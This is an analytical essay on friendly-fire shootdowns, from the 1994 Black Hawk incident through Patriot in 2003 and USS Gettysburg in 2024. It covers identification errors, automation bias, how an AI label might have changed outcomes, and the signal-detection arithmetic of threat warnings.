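Neither pilot made a second pass. Each Black Hawk carried six American flags, two feet by three, but the Air Force board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to see any markings at those speeds, heights and distances. The lead pilot said he had kept his descent brief because he feared ground fire, flying into the ground and possible threats from other aircraft.

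He then checked a book of aircraft silhouettes and announced two "Hinds", Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stubs at their sides, where a Hind carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown these tanks, and the Army had photographed its helicopters from the ground, which was little help to a fighter pilot looking down.

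The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman answered "tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead took it as confirmation. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron and the lead was a captain, but in the air a wingman follows the lead whatever their ranks. The wingman did not say that he could not identify the helicopters, and he fired at one on the lead's instruction. He told GAO that "we should have taken another pass."

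The order of the radio calls is in dispute. An investigating officer concluded that the lead pilot probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, without waiting for confirmation. A controller on the AWACS had radioed "copy Hinds", which acknowledged the lead pilot's call but didn't verify it. The identification rested on one pilot's brief look, although three people seemed to agree on it.

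### How expectation shaped what the pilot saw

Eflein lists four reasons for the lead pilot's certainty: the helicopters' location, missing IFF replies, camouflage and silhouettes. The location and missing replies had already led him to expect an enemy, so they could not also confirm what he saw. The fuel tanks made the silhouettes ambiguous. The camouflage was evidence against his identification, because the Black Hawks were dark green and Iraqi Hinds were desert tan.

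He also saw no Iraqi flag, and told GAO he had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He never thought they might be Black Hawks, although he had experience with them.

A pilot should use what he has learned before a flight, so expecting an enemy was not in itself a bias. The bias lay in how he treated new evidence. The true probabilities are unknown, but an example with invented numbers shows the effect a reply should have had. Suppose that, before querying the contact, he put the chance that it was friendly at 1 in 50. Suppose also that a friendly helicopter with a poor signal would produce a one-second Mode IV reply 5 times in 100, and that a fault would produce one from an Iraqi helicopter once in 1,000. The reply is then 50 times as likely from a friendly helicopter, which raises the chance that this one is friendly to about 1 in 2. A pilot could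 therefore have started out nearly sure of an enemy and still have had good reason to look again.

The lead pilot dismissed the friendly reply as a fault but treated every missing reply as evidence that the helicopters were hostile. Repeating the query added less evidence than it seemed to, because whatever blocked the first reply could have blocked the later ones too. His last query, just before he fired, was in Mode I, which had failed every time before.

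His memory of the Mode IV reply may also have changed. His statements of 14 and 23 April differ, and he was under investigation by the time he gave the second. Leveson and colleagues note that he had forgotten to turn on his cockpit recorder, so most of the evidence of what he saw is his own testimony.

### Haste, drift or poor control

Officers who ran the operation put much of the blame on the pilots' haste. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone at about 130 knots and threatened nobody. One officer told GAO that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them inside the no-fly zone. The orders required pilots to report an intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the commanders' representative on the AWACS, but these two did not. The representative was listening to the radio and could have stopped the attack, but he did not expect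 them to fire so soon.

The task force commander suspected that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots was a motive. F-16 pilots had made the only fighter shootdown of the operation, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, after which the director of operations repeated the reporting rule.

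This explanation fits the last eight minutes well, but some of its support comes from officers whom the Air Force had investigated over the same accident, which gave them a reason to stress the pilots' faults. It also doesn't explain why the AWACS crew said nothing.

Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, offers a different explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000): "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. A unit finds a shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal, while other units still assume that everyone follows the written rule.

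Practice around the Black Hawks had drifted in this way. Their crews kept using the IFF code and radio frequency for Turkey after entering Iraq, and the AWACS controllers had stopped handing them over to the controller for the no-fly zone because the helicopters usually stayed near its edge. These habits caused no harm until the helicopters flew deep into the zone while F-15s were searching it.

Snook concludes that the people involved behaved much as theory would predict. This conclusion is persuasive for the controllers, but less so for the pilots, who broke a reporting rule that the director of operations had stressed only days before. However, the board's legal adviser lent Snook some support by saying that calling the commanders' representative "may not have been common practice" among F-15 pilots.

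Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst using her method lists the conditions a system needs to be safe, such as "pilots must know who is in the zone", and asks who was responsible for each one at every level of command, what they believed and what feedback they got. In Iraq, Army helicopters and Air Force fighters had separate chains of command that met only near the top, at the task force commander. He flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks and saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that the F-15 pilots had the schedules too.

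Her analysis also shows that the helicopter and fighter crews, who were on different radio frequencies, could not have talked just by switching to the same one. The F-15s normally used radios that hopped between frequencies to resist jamming, and the helicopters could not follow them. The orders listed aircraft for which F-15 pilots should turn off the hopping, but left out Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars on to them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters.

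Snook blames the failure to hand over the helicopters partly on a broken computer terminal, which kept two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and colleagues object that controllers normally did not hand helicopters over even when they sat together. But their own method finds so many faults that it is hard to tell which mattered most. One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

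Snook and Leveson explain why two pilots' brief looks had become almost the last safeguard. The pilots' haste helps explain why that safeguard failed too, since they could easily have made a second pass. The military addressed both problems. Commanders tightened the rules for engaging helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times in the daily schedule and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone. The Black Hawks received compatible radios and white stripes on their rotor blades.

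### If an AI had identified the helicopters

If the F-15s had carried an AI that labelled the contact "hostile" before the visual pass, the label could hardly have made the outcome worse, because both pilots fired without one. But it would have given the lead pilot a fifth reason to be certain and the wingman another reason to keep quiet. Investigators might then have blamed automation bias for a shot that the pilots would have taken anyway.

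The model could easily have been wrong. If its training data had shown Black Hawks only without the extra tanks, its training would have had the same gap as the pilots'. If it had used the missing IFF replies and the flight schedule, it would have repeated the errors in both. The lead pilot would have taken its agreement as independent support, much as he took "tally two".

The rules of engagement would have made a "hostile" label from an AI more dangerous, because they let pilots destroy an Iraqi military aircraft in the zone even if it was doing nothing threatening. Eflein argues that such rules may have been too broad, and that narrower ones could have prevented the shootdown. If commanders had also accepted an AI label as positive identification, the pilots could have fired without a visual pass. The two visual passes were poor checks, but they were the pilots' last chance to notice the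 mistake.

An "unknown" label would probably have changed little before the pass. The contact was already unknown after the IFF queries and the calls to the AWACS, and the pilots followed the rules by going to look. The label could have helped if it had still read "unknown" when the lead pilot announced Hinds, because the disagreement would have been a reason to look again. But a pilot who had dismissed an encrypted friendly reply might have dismissed this too. "Hind or Black Hawk" would have been more useful because it included the possibility he never considered, though he would still have had to take it seriously.

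The most valuable information, the helicopters' friendly IFF replies, was already on the AWACS. Software could have matched those replies to the lead pilot's radar contact and warned him about four minutes before he fired, without any machine learning. It would have needed the replies themselves, because the crew had removed the helicopters from the picture on their screens. At his court-martial, the senior director said they did this because they did not know where the helicopters were and did not want to send commanders an inaccurate position. An AI that received only this edited picture would have had no sign of a friendly helicopter there.

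### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, reportedly after one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on them. All six crew members survived, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data listed all three as lost to friendly fire. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), citing unnamed sources, also calls it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. About a month after the Kuwait incident, an Iranian missile brought down one of the same pilots.

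These reports identify the kind of loss and the likely shooter but don't explain the mistake. The F/A-18 pilot may have received no IFF reply, misread a display, acted on a controller's wrong declaration or made some other error, and each would call for a different remedy.

No public evidence indicates that an AI identified the F-15Es or recommended the shots, so the incident cannot show how pilots respond to AI advice, although one published argument is that it shows a danger of AI systems. It supports only the weaker claim that an ally's fighter can still destroy friendly aircraft despite modern identification equipment. That is a reason to test an AI carefully before adding it to the cockpit, but also a reason to want better identification, which an AI might provide.

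If one pilot did shoot down all three aircraft, a single wrong belief may have led to every shot, just as the lead pilot's wrong belief led to both helicopters being shot down in 1994. An AI could spread such a mistake further, because several fighters using the same model might mislabel the same friendly formation at once.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and the pilot ejected safely. The first explanations conflicted. i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) reported on 5 December that an Iranian missile was the likely cause. Iran's military blamed American friendly fire, while a semi-official Iranian news agency credited the country's air defences.

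Evidence for friendly fire then emerged. US intelligence agencies had detected no ground flashes that might indicate Iranian fire, and intercepted messages reportedly showed Iranian officials asking who had brought down the jet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz*. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a New York Times report that, under the leading theory, a second F-16 had shot down the jet.

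On 6 December, US Central Command gave the military's first public explanation of the F-16 crash (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats against shipping and American forces. It was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly, and a full investigation was under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

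Central Command did not say what type the other aircraft was or mention AI. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that its pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy, as in 1994, or that the pilot aimed at a drone and the weapon locked on to the F-16. An AI that identifies aircraft might have helped in the first case, but it would not have kept the weapon on the drone in the second.

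## Air defence crews that fired on friendly aircraft: Patriot in 2003, Gettysburg in 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing on the battery's radar. In the other case, it had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist while the F/A-18 was flying nearby. These events are among the closest real parallels to a fighter pilot receiving a wrong AI identification, although Patriot's software used criteria that people had programmed rather than criteria learned from data.

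### How Patriot divides the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the radar tracks. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

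*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because it would fire only in a nuclear war and at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

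That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of such automation and urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, without success. Kahn and colleagues note that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

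### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when the missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home on a radar's signals, so the crew believed they were the target. They got no reply to an IFF query and fired in self-defence.

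The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and hit the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres. The same unit had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which probably made the operators more confident in the system.

Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

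The crew also had few ways to check the label. They could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link to give them the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

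The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had found Mode 4 working before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. If the failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the crew.

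The Patriot crew could have held fire, and the board concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed them while they waited. Battalion headquarters might have recognised a friendly track if it had shared a full picture with the battery, and a warning light might have led the Tornado's crew to report the aircraft's fault. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

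### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted another check before any further shot. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The political scientist Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

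The interceptor flew towards a nonexistent missile, activated its seeker and detected an F/A-18C. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

An IFF query would have been little use against this error, since neither a real ballistic missile nor a false track would reply. A radar free of the same interference might have shown the crew whether the track was real. Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements often move too fast for a crew to seek outside permission, but he does not say how many seconds this crew had.

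The tactical director could have prevented the launch by checking the mode first. The interceptor could also have been aborted in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting it. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight bias and maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command concluded that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but did not specify in its public summary which procedures. Without that detail, it is hard to judge between the two accounts.

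Automation bias explains only part of this shootdown. The tactical director accepted a false track, but he had not yet decided to fire at it. His order had an effect he did not intend because he had overlooked the mode the system was in. The Asiana trainee made a similar mistake with the thrust levers. Commanders had introduced the standby rule as a safeguard, but it made the director's mistake possible.

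### Trust that the Army had taught

In 2004 a general at the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's review identified over-reliance on the automation as a major contributor to both shootdowns. Hawley writes that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who describes the result as "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", with the operators only nominally in control.

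According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. Requiring human approval did not prevent those incidents. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

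The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Second, air defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq never mounted one.

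In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The share was this high because there were so few real missiles to engage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. A crew about to fire needs to know how often such a target turns out to be friendly, which it can't judge from the rate per sortie.

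Patriot did well at its main job of intercepting missiles. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Training the crews to distrust every label might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each target themselves.

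In a third friendly-fire incident, two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile, causing no casualties. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came from the Air Force, which barred Patriot units from firing after the F/A-18 shootdown, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to give that approval. The units fired nothing more during the invasion, and Hawley says that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The order resembled disuse imposed by a commander, since it removed much of Patriot's protection along with the danger to friendly aircraft.

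The Army accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the decisions leading to a shot, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also upgraded the software and adjusted the displays, according to Ding.

However, Hawley found that as of 2017 training was not substantially longer and soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Training on past accidents may teach crews to recognise those accidents without preparing them for new ones.

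### Bad rules, isolation and thin training

The crews' trust in the machine may account for only a minor part of the problem. The RAF's board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado case, and nearly all of them were decisions or faults outside the crew's control, such as the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and the aircraft's route. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied Leveson's control method to the accident and found that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. Even an unbiased crew would have had to interpret the same display without a Mode 4 reply.

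Ding traces the fault further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under its "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements at the start and operators try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it.

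He finds the same pattern in 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. The system's timing had drifted after long continuous operation. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but had not prioritised it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Without the missile label on the Tornado's track, the crew would almost certainly not have fired, because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. The label therefore caused the shot, but a commission error also requires that the crew had other evidence that the label was wrong, and this crew had very little. They might have called headquarters through the neighbouring battery, though perhaps not in time, or waited for the track to change. Their failure to do either is consistent with automation bias,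 but also with soldiers following their training in the belief that they had a minute to live.

The objection is therefore largely right about the Tornado. Tighter criteria would have prevented the label from appearing, whereas a more sceptical crew would still have had to risk waiting. But the objection does not rule out trust as a contributing factor, because the RAF's board criticised the firing doctrine and training that instilled that trust. Hawley holds both views. His laboratory's review began as a study of operator vigilance and ended with a warning against blaming operators too much.

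A fighter squadron could face the same problem if an AI's designers set its threshold for "hostile" to cover every enemy in the world and the squadron then flew against only one. The pilots could do little about the threshold in the air.

### USS Gettysburg

In 2003, the Patriot crews accepted wrong information from a computer. In 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets without knowing that the systems they used to recognise friendly aircraft were failing.

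USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. The cruiser carried Aegis, the Navy's combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, it was the first of its class to complete a deep modernisation, with an upgraded air defence suite. But the ship had rejoined the group only three days before the incident, and had operated with it on just seven of the previous 45 days.

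On 21 December 2024 the carrier launched strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Air Force Times gives a timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation, in Greenwich time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The planned strikes launch. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships. |
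| Before 23:25 | Observers on Gettysburg believe all friendly aircraft have landed. Two returning Super Hornets appear as "unknown". |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires a missile at each of them. |
| For almost five minutes after the first report | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

The first target was an F/A-18F returning from a refuelling mission. Its pilot thought the missile was heading for a drone, then saw it turn towards the jet. Both crew members ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered them from the sea. The crew of the second jet accelerated with their afterburners, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

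TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The mistake was believable because the strike group did face such missiles. It shot down two of them and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed that friendly symbols had appeared on the supposed missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

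### The crew did not know its aids had failed

Link 16 had returned about two hours before the shots, but it had been unreliable for weeks. IFF had also been failing. The display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes showed no replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. IFF replies could also fail to match the track that the ships and aircraft shared. Old replies are a particular problem because the display still appears to be working.

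People on the ship had known about these faults, but while the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

That belief changed the meaning of the jets' silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew put the chance of a contact being a cruise missile at 10% before checking IFF. A working system gets a reply from 98 of 100 friendly aircraft, and a missile never replies, so silence raises the chance of a missile to about 85%. If a fault hides nine out of ten friendly replies, silence raises it only to about 11%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will reason correctly but arrive at about 85% when the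 right figure is about 11%.

Other sources of information were also weak, so the crew had fewer chances to notice that IFF was wrong. The ship reduced its main radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that its helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. Gettysburg's officers had not taken part in planning the strikes, and the captain was surprised to learn that strike jets had joined the defence.

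The investigators found that the crew still had "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, and ruled that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The false belief made the silence misleading, but it does not explain why nobody put the other evidence together.

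The press accounts do not establish whether Aegis or a sailor first identified the jet as a cruise missile. If a sailor did, automation bias, in the sense of following a wrong label, played little part. Relying on the absence of a friendly signal is closer to an omission error, and here the unreported problem was in the automation itself.

The Navy found that the IFF software fault affected other ships. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had begun 15 training initiatives. Software repairs can remove known faults, but they do not ensure that crews will hear about new ones.

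Like Gettysburg's operators, the Tornado crew of 2003 believed that a failed identification system was working. The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a test after take-off in which each aircraft answers a query from a control authority. The test protects better than the warning because it can catch faults that the designers did not think to monitor.

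### A crew that misread correct data

In the Navy's worst Aegis accident, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis was working and showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

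Investigators blamed "scenario fulfillment", a form of expectation bias. Later examinations put more weight on information overload and poor displays. The screens had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes from different moments. According to Ding, Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s until he was screaming at his boss.

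Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. This account remains unproven, but it weakens the claim that the computer was right and only people made errors.

A general warning to be sceptical of automation would have suited the Patriot operators better than the Vincennes crew. The Vincennes's computer held the evidence that could have saved the airliner, so distrusting it would have made the crew's mistake harder to correct. In November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired, Kahn and colleagues published a comparison which found that the Navy's training and staffing for Aegis already favoured human judgment over automation, while the Army's for Patriot favoured automation.

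### From a crew to a single pilot

A fighter pilot usually has nobody else in the cockpit to check a label or notice that IFF has stopped working. These cases give only modest reason to think that a second person would help. Gettysburg had a room full of people and a captain with authority over them, and on the Patriot side the battalion's tactical director started the launch that killed Lieutenant White. A pilot working alone also avoids the danger of a watch change mid-flight. The handover comes before the flight, when ground crew hand over the aircraft and its list of faults. If engineers have retrained the AI since the last sortie, they would need to tell the pilot its known weaknesses then too.

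Unlike the Patriot crew, who could not leave, a pilot may be able to turn away, gain half a minute and query the contact again from another angle. Doing so gives up a good firing position and perhaps the first shot. Movement also makes a failed aid harder to recognise, because terrain, distance or the aircraft's own turn can interrupt the signal even when the aid is working. A pilot who has seen many brief dropouts may mistake a permanent failure for another dropout.

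Pilots could test the equipment on each other before a fight. If a pilot queries a wingman in plain view and gets no reply, one of the two sets has failed. Without that test, the pilot might later take a missing reply from an unknown aircraft as evidence that it is an enemy. The test takes seconds and needs no AI, but it would not reveal a fault that began afterwards.

A pilot is personally under threat, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were. They thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed riskier than firing, even though friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real missiles. That ratio would not hold against a strong enemy air force. A pilot there would more often be right to accept a "hostile" label quickly, but would have less time to notice if the label was wrong.

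## Threat warnings and false alarms

Fighter pilots had automated warnings long before AI, from equipment that detects enemy radars and missiles. When this equipment raises a false alarm, the pilot usually turns away or releases decoys and nobody dies. By contrast, the wrong label on the Patriot crew's screen led them to shoot down a Tornado. The danger of false alarms is that a pilot who has heard many of them will be slow to act on a real one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

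### How a warning system decides to alert

A radar warning receiver detects radars that are pointing at the aircraft. It measures the frequency, length, spacing and direction of their pulses, then compares the measurements with a library of known radars. When the AN/ALR-69, which many American F-16s have carried, finds a match, it displays a symbol for that radar, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If the radar is an immediate threat, the pilot also hears a distinctive sound. Different radars can send similar pulses, so a match may be ambiguous.

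A missile-approach warner detects the missile itself, usually with sensors that pick up ultraviolet or infrared light from its hot exhaust. It is the main protection against heat-seeking missiles, which emit no radar signal. The software tracks each bright spot and checks whether it behaves like something on a collision course, for example by growing brighter while its direction hardly changes. Fires, sunlight and other aircraft's flares can pass that check. An attack on a low-flying helicopter is over so quickly that the US Army's AN/AAR-57 can respond without the crew acting, according to R&D World.

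Both systems have to decide whether to warn the pilot on incomplete evidence, because waiting for more would use up the time to escape. An undetected missile can destroy the aircraft, while a false alarm usually only wastes some flares, distracts the pilot and perhaps leads them to abandon an attack. The Army sped up production of the AN/AAR-57 Common Missile Warning System after a missile brought down a Chinook helicopter in November 2003 (U.S. Army, *Aircraft survivability equipment saving lives in war*).

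A missed missile does far more harm than a false alarm, which justifies alerting on weak evidence. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad, and the chance that a bright spot is a missile is p. The expected harm is then 100 × p if the system stays silent and 1 × (1 − p) if it alerts. The two are equal when p is 1/101, so the system should alert at any chance above about 1%. The alarms of a system designed this way will often be false. But the reasoning assumes that the pilot responds to every alarm, however many earlier ones were false.

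### The threshold trade-off

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives names to the four possible outcomes:

| | Real threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Signal detection theory separates a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells threats from harmless signals, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it alerts. In a simple example, a detector gives every signal a score, and the scores of harmless signals and threats form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. At one threshold, it catches 95% of threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless signals. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to 1% would cut detection to about 83%. Lowering it to catch 99% of threats would raise false alarms to about 17%. Because changing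 the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, engineers who want to reduce both have to improve the sensitivity, with a better sensor or better software.

### How often an alarm is true

A pilot who hears an alarm needs to know the chance that it is true. This depends on the detector and also on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among the signals it examines. If H is the share of threats detected, F the share of harmless signals that cause an alarm, and B the base rate, then

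chance that an alarm is true = (H × B) / (H × B + F × (1 − B)).

If 1% of 10,000 signals are threats, the detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms detects 95 of the 100 threats but also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless signals. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true. The table compares these results with those at a base rate of 20%.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of a threat despite silence |
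|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 1.3% |

The same warning is therefore usually false on a quiet patrol but usually correct over a well-defended target, so a pilot who learned to ignore it on patrols would have the wrong habit over the target. The absence of a warning also becomes less reliable as the base rate of threats rises, though in this example it is still correct almost 99% of the time.

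Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) cite an earlier result that people may perform better with an alarm than without one only if false alarms are fairly rare.

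Up-to-date intelligence can help a pilot judge which base rate applies. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Air Force special operations crews used AI to send threat intelligence to cockpits in two to three seconds, a job that would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Their commander said the tool had saved many aircraft but gave no false-alarm rate. The tool is not a warning sensor, but a pilot who learns from it that a missile battery has just moved nearby has good reason to take the next alarm more seriously.

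### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

Alarm researchers distinguish complying with a warning from "reliance", which means assuming safety when the system is silent. Lee and See use the word more broadly. In principle, each behavior depends on only one kind of error. A pilot should comply less if many alarms are false, and check more during silence if the system misses many threats.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often 138 undergraduates responded to alarms while working on a demanding task. The alarms varied in urgency, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-nothing strategy.

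Responding to alarms only as often as they prove true is usually a poor strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, three quarters of the real threats go unanswered. When ignoring a real threat is far worse than answering a false alarm, it is better to answer every alarm.

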